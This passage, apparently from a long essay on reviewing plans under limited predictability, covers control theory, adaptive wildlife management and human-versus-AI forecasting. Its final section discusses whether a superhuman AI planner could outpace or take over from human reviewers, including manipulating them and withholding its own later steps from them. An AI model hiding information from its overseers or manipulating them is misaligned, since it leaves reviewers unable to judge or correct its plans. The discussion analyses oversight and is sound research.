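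A reviewer who uses the planner's simulator will repeat its errors. If the planner assumed fixed behaviour, another 10,000 runs would still show masks preventing about 5,100 infections. The problem gets worse when the planner uses the simulator to search for the best plan. Suppose the planner tries 100 equally good plans, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors, typically of 10 lives. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 25 lives better than it is.

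A second model helps only if other people build it on different assumptions. Victoria's government often sent the same question to several modelling groups to work on independently. A reviewer can also ask each group to predict the effect of a past policy that it did not use to fit its model.

### Uses that don't require an accurate forecast

An agent-based model can reveal responses that nobody had considered. Around 2000, when the Nasdaq stock exchange was preparing to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, it commissioned a model of the change. Some of the simulated traders could learn new strategies. The modellers warned that "parasitic" strategies might become more effective. One such strategy is to get ahead of another trader's order by offering a slightly better price, which cost 6.25 cents a share under the old system but would cost only one cent under the new one.

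*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) reports that Nasdaq's own study found more of this behaviour after the switch in 2001. Outkin, who helped to build the model, judges that the evidence supports most of its predictions. Some predictions were too vague to test the model severely, such as a rise in trading volume of between 15% and 600%. But a warning about a new strategy can be useful even if nobody knows how common the strategy will become, because the exchange can start to watch for it.

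*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports a similar use in emergency planning, a simulation of about 13,000 people at a university graduation ceremony in a stadium. The planners found it useful for noticing problems they had not thought of and for drawing out what experienced staff knew but had never written down. They did not need it to predict exactly how a crowd would move.

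A model can also show which assumptions matter most. When Poledna and colleagues gave their model the actual figures for exports, imports and government spending, its typical error in forecasting GDP three years ahead fell from about 3% to 1.3%, so much of the original error came from not knowing those figures. In the mask example, total infections depend more on whether people react to rising cases than on whether they wear masks. A reviewer should therefore ask how people behaved in earlier outbreaks before asking for a more precise estimate of how well masks work.

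## Replanning as results arrive

A planner who can't forecast a plan's later effects may still be able to correct them as they appear. One such closed-loop plan uses small pushes to hold a chaotic system on an unstable orbit. Factories, wildlife agencies and governments also plan this way, though it works less well where results come in slowly.

Suppose a plan's error starts at 0.01 and doubles at each step, and the plan fails if the error reaches 1. An open-loop plan, with every step fixed in advance, lasts log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 steps. In a closed-loop plan, the planner might measure the error every three steps and correct it back to 0.01. The error then never exceeds 0.08, however long the plan runs.

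Checking every six steps would also work, since the error would peak at 0.64, but checking every seven would let it reach 1.28, which is too high. If each measurement takes two steps to arrive, the correction reduces the error only to 0.04, and with a check every three steps it peaks at 0.32. With the same checks and a four-step delay, the plan fails. The interval between checks plus the delay has to be shorter than the 6.6 steps for which a forecast lasts.

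### Plan several steps, take one

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, turns this idea into an algorithm. At each step a controller measures the state of the system, calculates the best actions for the next N steps, carries out only the first of them, and starts again. It chooses the actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

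subject to

x(0) = measured state, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), x(k) in X, u(k) in U

Here ℓ is the cost of one step and f is the model that predicts the next state. X and U are the sets of permitted states and actions, defined by limits such as a maximum temperature or the range of a valve. V is the terminal cost, an estimate of the total cost after step N.

Engineers at Shell Oil began using a version of this method in the 1970s. One early use was in a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol. These units often make the most money when they run close to a temperature or pressure limit, so the controller has to look ahead to avoid crossing it.

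Ideally, the controller would plan over an unlimited future, but that is usually impossible to compute. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) explains that replacing the unlimited problem with a series of short ones can make the system unstable. An invented example shows how. A deviation doubles at each step unless the controller pushes against it:

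next deviation = 2 × deviation + push

Each step costs the square of the deviation plus the square of the push, and there is no terminal cost.

| Steps the controller plans ahead | Factor by which the deviation changes at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.385 |
| Unlimited | 0.382 |

With a one-step plan, the controller never pushes, because a push adds a penalty now and reduces the deviation only at the next step. A two-step plan stops the deviation from growing but never reduces it. With a five-step plan, the controller does almost as well as with a plan of unlimited length, because the deviation has shrunk so much by the fifth step that later penalties hardly affect the best first push.

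A good terminal cost can replace most of this foresight. If V is 4.24 times the square of the deviation, a one-step plan performs as well as an unlimited one. A suitable V is often hard to find for real systems, so some engineers use a longer plan instead, although the computation grows rapidly with its length. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) gives a condition for calculating how many steps are enough to guarantee stability.

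Replanning more often does not make up for a plan that is too short. Suppose a heating system takes three hours to warm a building, but its controller plans only two hours ahead. Each plan includes the cost of heating but none of the warmth, so the heating stays off. Replanning every minute instead of every hour gives the same result, and the building keeps getting colder.

### How much feedback control needs

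Feedback must also carry enough information. Suppose a controller can locate a deviation only to within a range of width 1. If deviations double at each step, the range will be 2 wide at the next step. A one-bit message can identify which half contains the deviation, bringing the range back to 1. With less than one bit per step, the controller's uncertainty grows without limit.

The data-rate theorem generalises this to any linear system, in which effects are proportional to causes. To stabilise such a system, feedback must satisfy

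bits per step > sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable growth factors λ

A growth factor is unstable if its magnitude is above 1. If deviations double in one direction, triple in a second and shrink in a third, control requires more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits per step. The shrinking direction needs no feedback. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the same formula for the smallest data rate that can hold a nonlinear system at an equilibrium point. For the chaotic insect population with a slope of −1.8 at its fixed point, that rate is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits a year.

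The theorem gives the amount of feedback needed to control a system even where prediction fails. To predict the doubling system ten steps further ahead, a forecaster must know its starting state 1,024 times as precisely, which takes ten more bits. A controller can get those bits from feedback one at a time, as it needs them, and can continue indefinitely. When errors grow faster, forecasts fail sooner and the controller needs more feedback.

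Some monitoring therefore provides too little information to control a problem. A monthly report that rates a problem from one to four carries at most two bits. If deviations double every week, keeping them within bounds requires more than 4.3 bits a month, so no response based on that report alone can do it.

Meeting the minimum data rate doesn't guarantee good control. Large deviations can still occur if noise sometimes garbles the messages, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over some common kinds of link, the probability of a deviation falls only slowly as its size increases. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that uncertainty about the system itself adds a further limit. People who manage fisheries or cities rarely know the growth factors at all, so they can't use the theorem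 as a design formula, but it still gives them a reason to be wary of sparse monitoring.

### Learning which model is right

A controller in a refinery has a well-tested model. Managers of wildlife often have several models that disagree, and the ecologists C. S. Holling (1978) and Carl Walters (1986) developed adaptive management for that situation. Managers write down the rival models, give each a weight, and choose an action that does well given those weights. They record what each model predicts, monitor the result, and update the weights:

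new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the result

Suppose one model predicts 8 million ducks next spring and another predicts 7 million, each with a typical error of 1 million. The models start with equal weights, and observers then count 7.2 million ducks. That count is 1.35 times as likely under the second model, so its weight rises to 57%. If the second model is right, its weight will take about six typical years to reach 95%. If the two predictions differed by only 0.3 million, it would take about 65 years.

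### Thirty years of duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995. For the middle of the country, it relies on mallard counts.

Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces the number of ducks. Hunting deaths may be additive, coming on top of natural deaths, or compensatory, so that fewer of the remaining ducks die of other causes. Biologists also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Combining the two views on each question gave four models, and the agency started them with equal weights.

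Each year the agency chose among a few standard seasons. In the states along the Mississippi, a liberal season now lasts 60 days with a limit of six ducks a day, and a restrictive one lasts 30 days with a limit of three. Each model then predicted the next spring's population, and the agency updated the weights after crews surveyed the breeding grounds.

The weights changed little until 1999, when mallard numbers rose by more than any of the four models had predicted. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021) suggests that all four may have left out something important. Updating can't identify the missing factor, because it only moves weight between the four models. By 2019 the models in which hunting deaths add to deaths from other causes had 72% of the weight, and those in which crowding has a weak effect, an overlapping group, had more than 99%. The agency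 cautions that a model can predict well for reasons largely unrelated to the biology it assumes.

The weights also depended on how the agency built the models. According to *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions* (2002), additive deaths had much less support under the revised models than under the old ones. Later counts moved the weights back towards additive deaths, and *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) reports that this led to a more cautious hunting policy. The agency has since replaced the four models with one that estimates the strength of both effects from the data.

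Hunters have had liberal seasons throughout despite the more cautious policy, according to the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) reports that the agency has no experience yet with the current moderate and restrictive seasons. The agency expects hunters to shoot 11% of adult male mallards in a liberal season and 5.5% in a restrictive one, but the 5.5% estimate depends on earlier beliefs about how the seasons differ.

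Managers could have varied the seasons partly to learn from the results, which is called active adaptive management. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that the passive approach would do nearly as well, given the models and seasons considered. But the passive approach left a gap in the evidence that matters more now that mallard numbers are low. Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer (2026), in *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026*, estimated 5.9 million mallards in the main survey area, 26% below the long-term average. Ducks Unlimited, a wetland conservation group founded by hunters, reports that biologists blame drought and lost habitat more than hunting. They may be right, but three decades of liberal seasons provide little direct evidence of what a shorter season would do.

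The programme's clearest success may be political. *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, Boomer and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the programme reduced long-standing conflict over the rules. People who disagreed about the biology could agree in advance on what each new count would mean. They found it harder to agree on goals. *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson and Williams, 1999) describes unresolved value judgements, such as how to share out the harvest, as the greatest threat to the programme.

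### Cold water for the humpback chub

Disagreements about values have caused more trouble at Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon. When the reservoir behind the dam is low, warm surface water passes through the turbines and carries smallmouth bass with it. The bass eat the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. Biologists first found bass breeding below the dam in 2022.

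The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, responded with "cool mix" flows. From July to November 2024 it mixed in colder water from outlets about 100 feet deeper than the turbine intakes, to make the river too cold for the bass to breed. It did this again for a shorter period in 2025. The Bureau's *Nonnative Fish Strategic Plan* (2026) reports no suspected young bass in either year. Because the river's temperature also depends on the reservoir, researchers compared the 2024 results with a forecast of what would have happened without the flows (Society for Freshwater Science abstract, 2026).

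The deep outlets have no turbines, so water released through them generates no electricity. The Washington Times (2026) put the cost of replacement power at $25 million for June to October 2026. It also reported that the river would probably pass 60°F, above which bass can breed, in mid-June. The bureau did not make the releases that summer. A conservationist told Newsday that the flows had proved the most effective defence against the bass, while utilities objected to paying millions for power that was less likely to be renewable. Managers had learned a good deal about the fish from two years of monitoring, but the results did not show how much electricity customers should pay to protect them.

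Other experiments at the dam need the right conditions and an agency able to act. In autumn 2025 the river had enough sediment for a planned high flow, but operational constraints and a government shutdown prevented it, according to a Bureau of Reclamation (2025) meeting summary. More monitoring isn't always worthwhile, either. In models that the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) published, counting young rainbow trout helped managers time their trout-control flows, but not enough to lower long-run costs.

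### Why few projects carry out the whole method

Many projects are described as adaptive, but few complete the cycle. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the literature and found 1,336 relevant articles. Only 61 claimed to carry out adaptive management. They described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support them. Other projects may have used the method without publishing. The review also found that some authors call adaptive management increasingly common and others call it rare, partly because they use the term differently.

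Walters reviewed more than 100 cases in 2007 and gave three main reasons for failure: agencies did not pay for enough monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few people would take on organising a complex programme. Better models also don't settle disputes about aims, as the Glen Canyon case shows. Williams and Brown (2018) therefore argue that managers should periodically revisit their objectives and options as well as their models.

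### When replanning comes too late

Even a complete replanning cycle can't undo an irreversible step, so the forecast has to be good enough before the step begins. Doctors who use adaptive dosing against cancer can pause and restart the drug, but Queensland could not remove its cane toads after releasing them.

A reversible step can also do lasting harm if the harm appears late. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically develops 20 to 50 years after exposure. A yearly review of newly exposed workers would have found nothing wrong for decades.

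If harm grows exponentially, a reviewer can estimate how large it will be by the time the planner has reversed the step:

final harm = smallest detectable harm × 2^(delay / doubling time)

The delay includes the wait for results, the wait for the next decision and the time it takes to undo the step. Suppose monitoring first detects harm at 10 units, harm doubles every year, decisions come once a year, and undoing the step takes two years. Harm could reach 10 × 2³ = 80 units. With quarterly decisions it would reach at most 48. If people can tolerate at most 50, the reviewer could approve the plan with quarterly decisions but not the one with yearly decisions.

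This calculation assumes that somebody is measuring the right thing. In the earlier insecticide example, regular reviews of the death rate would have given false reassurance for four generations.

The commitments people make in response to a policy can make it costly to reverse, even when the law is easy to change. In 2007 Spain promised solar plants high prices for their electricity, and investors built far more of them than the government had expected. When the government cut the payments from 2010 onwards, the plants already existed, and investors brought dozens of arbitration claims.

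### Can a plan change and still be credible?

Spain's experience illustrates a general objection to replanning that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants to stop people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect any houses built there. But once the houses are there, the best decision is to protect them. People foresee this and build. A government that makes the best decision at every stage can therefore end up with a worse result than one that binds itself in advance.

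The usual reply is that a government can commit to a rule for changing its plan instead of to a fixed plan. For duck hunting, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service publishes a table that gives the season for each combination of mallard and pond numbers. In the 2025 table, with 5 million ponds and a liberal season the year before, 5.25 million mallards or more meant another liberal season. About 5 million meant a moderate season, 4.25 to 4.75 million a restrictive one, and 4 million or fewer a closed one. Under the agency's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), it will publish hunting limits every three years, or sooner if its decision rules call for a change.

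At Glen Canyon, by contrast, the plan lists experiments that the Bureau of Reclamation may carry out and lets it judge when conditions are right. The plan favors a "responsive and flexible" approach (quoted in Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). This lets managers respond to surprises, but it also gives the utilities and conservationists a reason to fight over each decision.

An announced rule helps only if people expect the government to follow it even when doing so is painful. The duck table has not yet been tested this way, because it has never prescribed anything stricter than a liberal season. Kydland and Prescott's government also had a rule, but nobody expected it to follow the rule. People may also try to influence the number that triggers a change if they can, which makes the number a less reliable guide.

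### Approving one step at a time

New York's toll is due to rise from $9 to $12 in 2028 and to $15 in 2031. A reviewer who had to approve only the first increase would need a three-year forecast, and could base it on how drivers had responded to the $9 toll.

The reviewer would also need to know which indicators the agencies will watch and what they will compare them with. Traffic counts arrive every day, but experts were still arguing about air quality in the South Bronx 19 months after the toll began. The city might therefore need more air monitors there before it raises the toll.

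The agencies would then have to name a trigger for going back to $9, such as a rise in pollution of a set size and duration. They should choose it before anyone has seen the results, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

Finally, the reviewer would ask whether the agencies could undo the increase before any harm became visible. They could lower the toll within weeks, but that would not repair the lungs of children who had spent years breathing exhaust from diverted trucks. The trigger for that harm would have to be something that changes earlier, such as the number of trucks on the local highways.

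## How far ahead human and AI forecasts of social events have been useful

A reviewer who approves a plan one step at a time still needs a forecast that stays accurate until the step's results arrive. Researchers have no formula for how far ahead elections, wars or people's lives can be predicted, so they estimate it by collecting many forecasts and checking them against what happens.

They usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

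Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers 10% every time averages 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. If half the events happen, answering 50% every time averages 0.25.

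Differences in question difficulty make it hard to compare accuracy across lead times. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists. Forecasts less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those more than five years ahead averaged 0.140 (lower is better). The long-range forecasts probably scored better because their questions were easier, perhaps because more of them concerned things that people rightly thought unlikely.

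Following the same question over time doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the question is whether an earthquake will strike a region by 31 December, and the chance is 0.1% a day. A year ahead, the right forecast is 31%. With 30 days left and no earthquake so far, it is 3%. The forecasts become more confident and score better, although nobody has become better at predicting earthquakes.

### Experts and volunteers

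The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to some of the same data and rejected the common claim that the book proves experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

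The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates for economic indicators and changes of leader or policy, though base rates are a much harder test than chance. Accuracy fell with lead time, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. The main study had no data beyond five years, so it can't show whether longer forecasts are useful.

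Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reproduces the project's results by how far ahead the forecasts were made. The measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

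About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers scored close to 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it. Superforecasters did about as well at 375 days as at 125, which suggests their skill would have lasted beyond a year. Near the closing date almost everyone was right, but some of that improvement probably came from earthquake-type questions.

### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

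In their 2024 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts.

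| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists still had about half the error of the base rate after 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened in that time and a 9% chance to those that didn't. Border specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly ahead of the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists know less about what makes borders move. The base rates in the table are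 the frequencies observed afterwards, which nobody could have known in advance, so beating them is harder than it looks.

The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

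They add that history runs only once. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and they scored better because none happened. But if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for 25 years, and the specialists would have scored well by luck.

### Predicting single lives

Many social plans are about families rather than countries, and researchers have far more data on families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which researchers gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been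 evicted.

The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assigning everyone the average. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

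The choice of outcomes doesn't seem to explain this. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes from the same study. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex models usually did little better than a simple one.

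To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. One boy had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother noticed, and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these events. Other errors came from things the surveys had missed or had measured too coarsely, but the interviews did not reveal a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

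*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in the Netherlands in which researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. The contest also estimated how good such predictions could possibly be. Some researchers used a detailed survey of 1,382 people, and others used government records on about six million. The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. These two figures combine into an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The best model using government records scored 0.59, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because births were rarer in that group.

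Sivak and colleagues then simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model with accurate data on everyone's age, relationship and intentions would have scored only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best model scored lower than that, so some of its error came from missing data, imperfect methods or kinds of chance that the simulation left out. Very different methods scored about the same, and combining the best models didn't help, so several methods can reach similar scores while all staying below the limit set by biological chance.

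These contests tested exact forecasts about individuals, but a city planning new schools needs only a statistical forecast of how many children will be born.

### AI systems draw level with the best people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from statistical series, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and forecasters see the current market price or crowd forecast for each one.

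In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. Others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute warned that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, and that its human forecasts date from 2024 and become a less reliable comparison over time.

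Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The comparison also includes little human data. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026.

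Dominus also tested whether anyone on ForecastBench adds much to the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a less accurate price from ten days earlier. About a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard beat that older price, though some may have done so by luck.

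Simpler systems depend heavily on the market price. Without it, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price. A reviewer usually has no such price to consult, because few people bet on the effects of plans such as a new bus lane.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares new forecasts from a team of professional forecasters with those from a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

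These results provide little evidence about long lead times. Metaculus ran the spring round from January to April 2026, and all its questions were settled by the end of May. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions are also mostly short-range. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. There also seems to be no published comparison of people and AI systems by lead time.

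### A shared ceiling or a passing stage

Current scores are consistent with two explanations. AI systems may have matched the best human forecasters because both are near the limit of what anyone could forecast from the available information, or AI systems may be about to overtake people, as they have in other fields.

The size of the disagreement between human and AI forecasts can help show whether they have reached a ceiling on accuracy. If two forecasters average their probabilities, the Brier score of the average is the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. If people and AI systems both score 0.10 but typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average would score 0.10 − 0.2²/4 = 0.09, so neither had reached the ceiling. Close agreement would be weaker evidence for a ceiling, because both may have followed the same market price.

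The next few seasons will also help show whether forecasts are near a ceiling. A ceiling becomes more likely if newer models keep improving at other tasks but only match fresh human teams on the same questions, whereas if the models forecast clearly better, people were not at the limit. Researchers should make this comparison separately for each lead time, since people and models might both be near the ceiling for events next month and far below it for events five years away. For some questions, they could also estimate the ceiling independently, as Sivak and colleagues did for births.

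### Forecasting what a plan would change

Nearly all these forecasts predict what will happen, but a reviewer needs to know what a plan would change. As with New York's toll, this requires one forecast with the plan and one without it, and only the forecast for whichever option is chosen can be scored.

Suppose a government is considering a new employment law. Anna thinks unemployment has a 40% chance of rising with the law and a 30% chance without it. Ben also says 40% with the law, but 60% without it. The government passes the law and unemployment rises. Both get a Brier score of 0.36, although Anna thought the law would make a rise more likely and Ben thought it would make one less likely. Their forecasts for unemployment without the law can never be scored, because the law passed.

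Even an accurate forecast of what will follow a law may be misleading about the law's effect. Governments often pass laws to reduce unemployment when they already expect economic trouble, so unemployment may tend to rise afterwards even if it would have risen more without the laws.

When a plan is tried in many places chosen at random, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict its effects. If 40 towns draw lots for a new training scheme, forecasters can predict the average difference in outcomes between the towns that get it and those that don't. A record of such predictions would be more useful to a reviewer than a good score on elections, because skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other, as Li and Ji found with their simulated survey participants.

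Randomized trials work only for plans that many places can try separately, so they couldn't have tested forecasts of how a toll would affect Manhattan.

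## Whether shared limits narrow the gap between a superhuman planner and its reviewers

An AI system that plans far better than people may foresee consequences that its reviewers would miss. But if nobody can forecast a plan's distant consequences, greater skill is no help with them. Some researchers have concluded that people would be at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. Applied to the review of plans, their argument runs as follows:

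1. Some of a plan's consequences lie beyond every forecaster's predictability horizon.
2. For those consequences, a superhuman planner can do no better than the base rate.
3. A competent reviewer can use the base rate too.
4. The planner therefore has an advantage in foresight only for nearer consequences.

### The most that a planner can gain

Log loss makes this argument exact. In Catt's terms, every forecaster's expected loss is

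expected loss = H(Y) − F + A

H(Y) is the loss from forecasting the base rate, F is forecastability at the given lead time, and A is approximation error. Subtracting the planner's loss from the reviewer's gives

planner's lead = (planner's F − reviewer's F) + (reviewer's A − planner's A)

If the planner and the reviewer have the same information, the first bracket is zero. A reviewer who forecasts the base rate doesn't use that information, so the reviewer's A equals F. The planner's A is at least zero, so the planner's lead is at most F.

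In the earlier example of the tunnel that jams on half of all mornings, even a perfect planner would lead this reviewer by only 0.368 nats one day ahead and 0.006 nats ten days ahead. Because F doesn't depend on the forecasting method, a reviewer with good records can estimate how far ahead a planner could forecast, even without understanding its method.

The bound applies only to reviewers who know when to fall back on the base rate. In the same example, the overconfident forecaster does 1.37 nats worse than a perfect planner when forecasting ten days ahead.

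### A human chief executive with AI advisers

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman published the fullest version of the argument in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They discuss whether an AI system with long-term goals of its own could overpower humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they think the people opposing such a system would have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks.

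One thought experiment compares a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. AI engineers would be very useful because people can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its merits. But nobody can judge a ten-year business strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns to skill at long horizons. As the lead time grows, a good forecast at first requires more skill and data. Eventually the system becomes unpredictable, and the best forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb.

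An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human executive could follow the reasoning and later check the market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that has no short explanation, as when a chess program gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in business, because events are much less predictable than moves on a chessboard.

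Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

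This is weak evidence about a superhuman planner. Boards and voters also choose leaders for other qualities, and few people have all of them. In the same data, executives of larger companies scored higher, while those at companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The scores also come from Swedish conscripts, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

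### Where extra intelligence stops paying

According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a superintelligence might have little room to outperform people at a task if the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. AI Impacts, the group behind the pinball calculation, gives examples of both in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Noughts and crosses is easy, while planning a pinball's path over many bounces is impossible. Chess lies between them, and computers play it far better than people.

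AI Impacts partly agrees with Barak and Edelman's argument but corrects it. The benefit of skill depends on how chaotic the system is, as well as on how far ahead the forecast looks. The skill needed for the best possible forecast need not fall at long range, because good rules of thumb are hard to find, but each further increase in intelligence helps less. If leaders also need charisma, that would explain the Swedish scores.

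Even so, AI Impacts thinks that people with narrow AI tools would probably not keep up with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. The argument supports a smaller gap than one might expect, but not one close to zero.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to manipulation, which matters if a planner might try to influence its reviewer. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts reports that their Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. If some human reactions are inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for long. A scheme that depends on a long series of exact reactions would then be implausible. Unpredictability protects people less against ordinary persuasion, since confidence tricksters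 only need to know what usually works.

### When the planner knows more

The formal bound assumes that the planner and the reviewer have the same information. Suppose the planner has arranged roadworks in the tunnel 60 days from now and hasn't told the reviewer. Today's traffic doesn't help predict traffic that morning, but the planner is almost certain there will be a jam, so its forecast scores about 0.69 nats better than that of a reviewer who gives a jam a 50% chance. Planners usually know more than outsiders about their own later steps, so a reviewer should ask for those steps as well as the planner's data.

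In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) argues that people and AI share some limits on prediction. Neither could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election. Sunstein attributes this to inadequate data, not randomness, because such outcomes depend on a vast number of factors and on how people influence one another.

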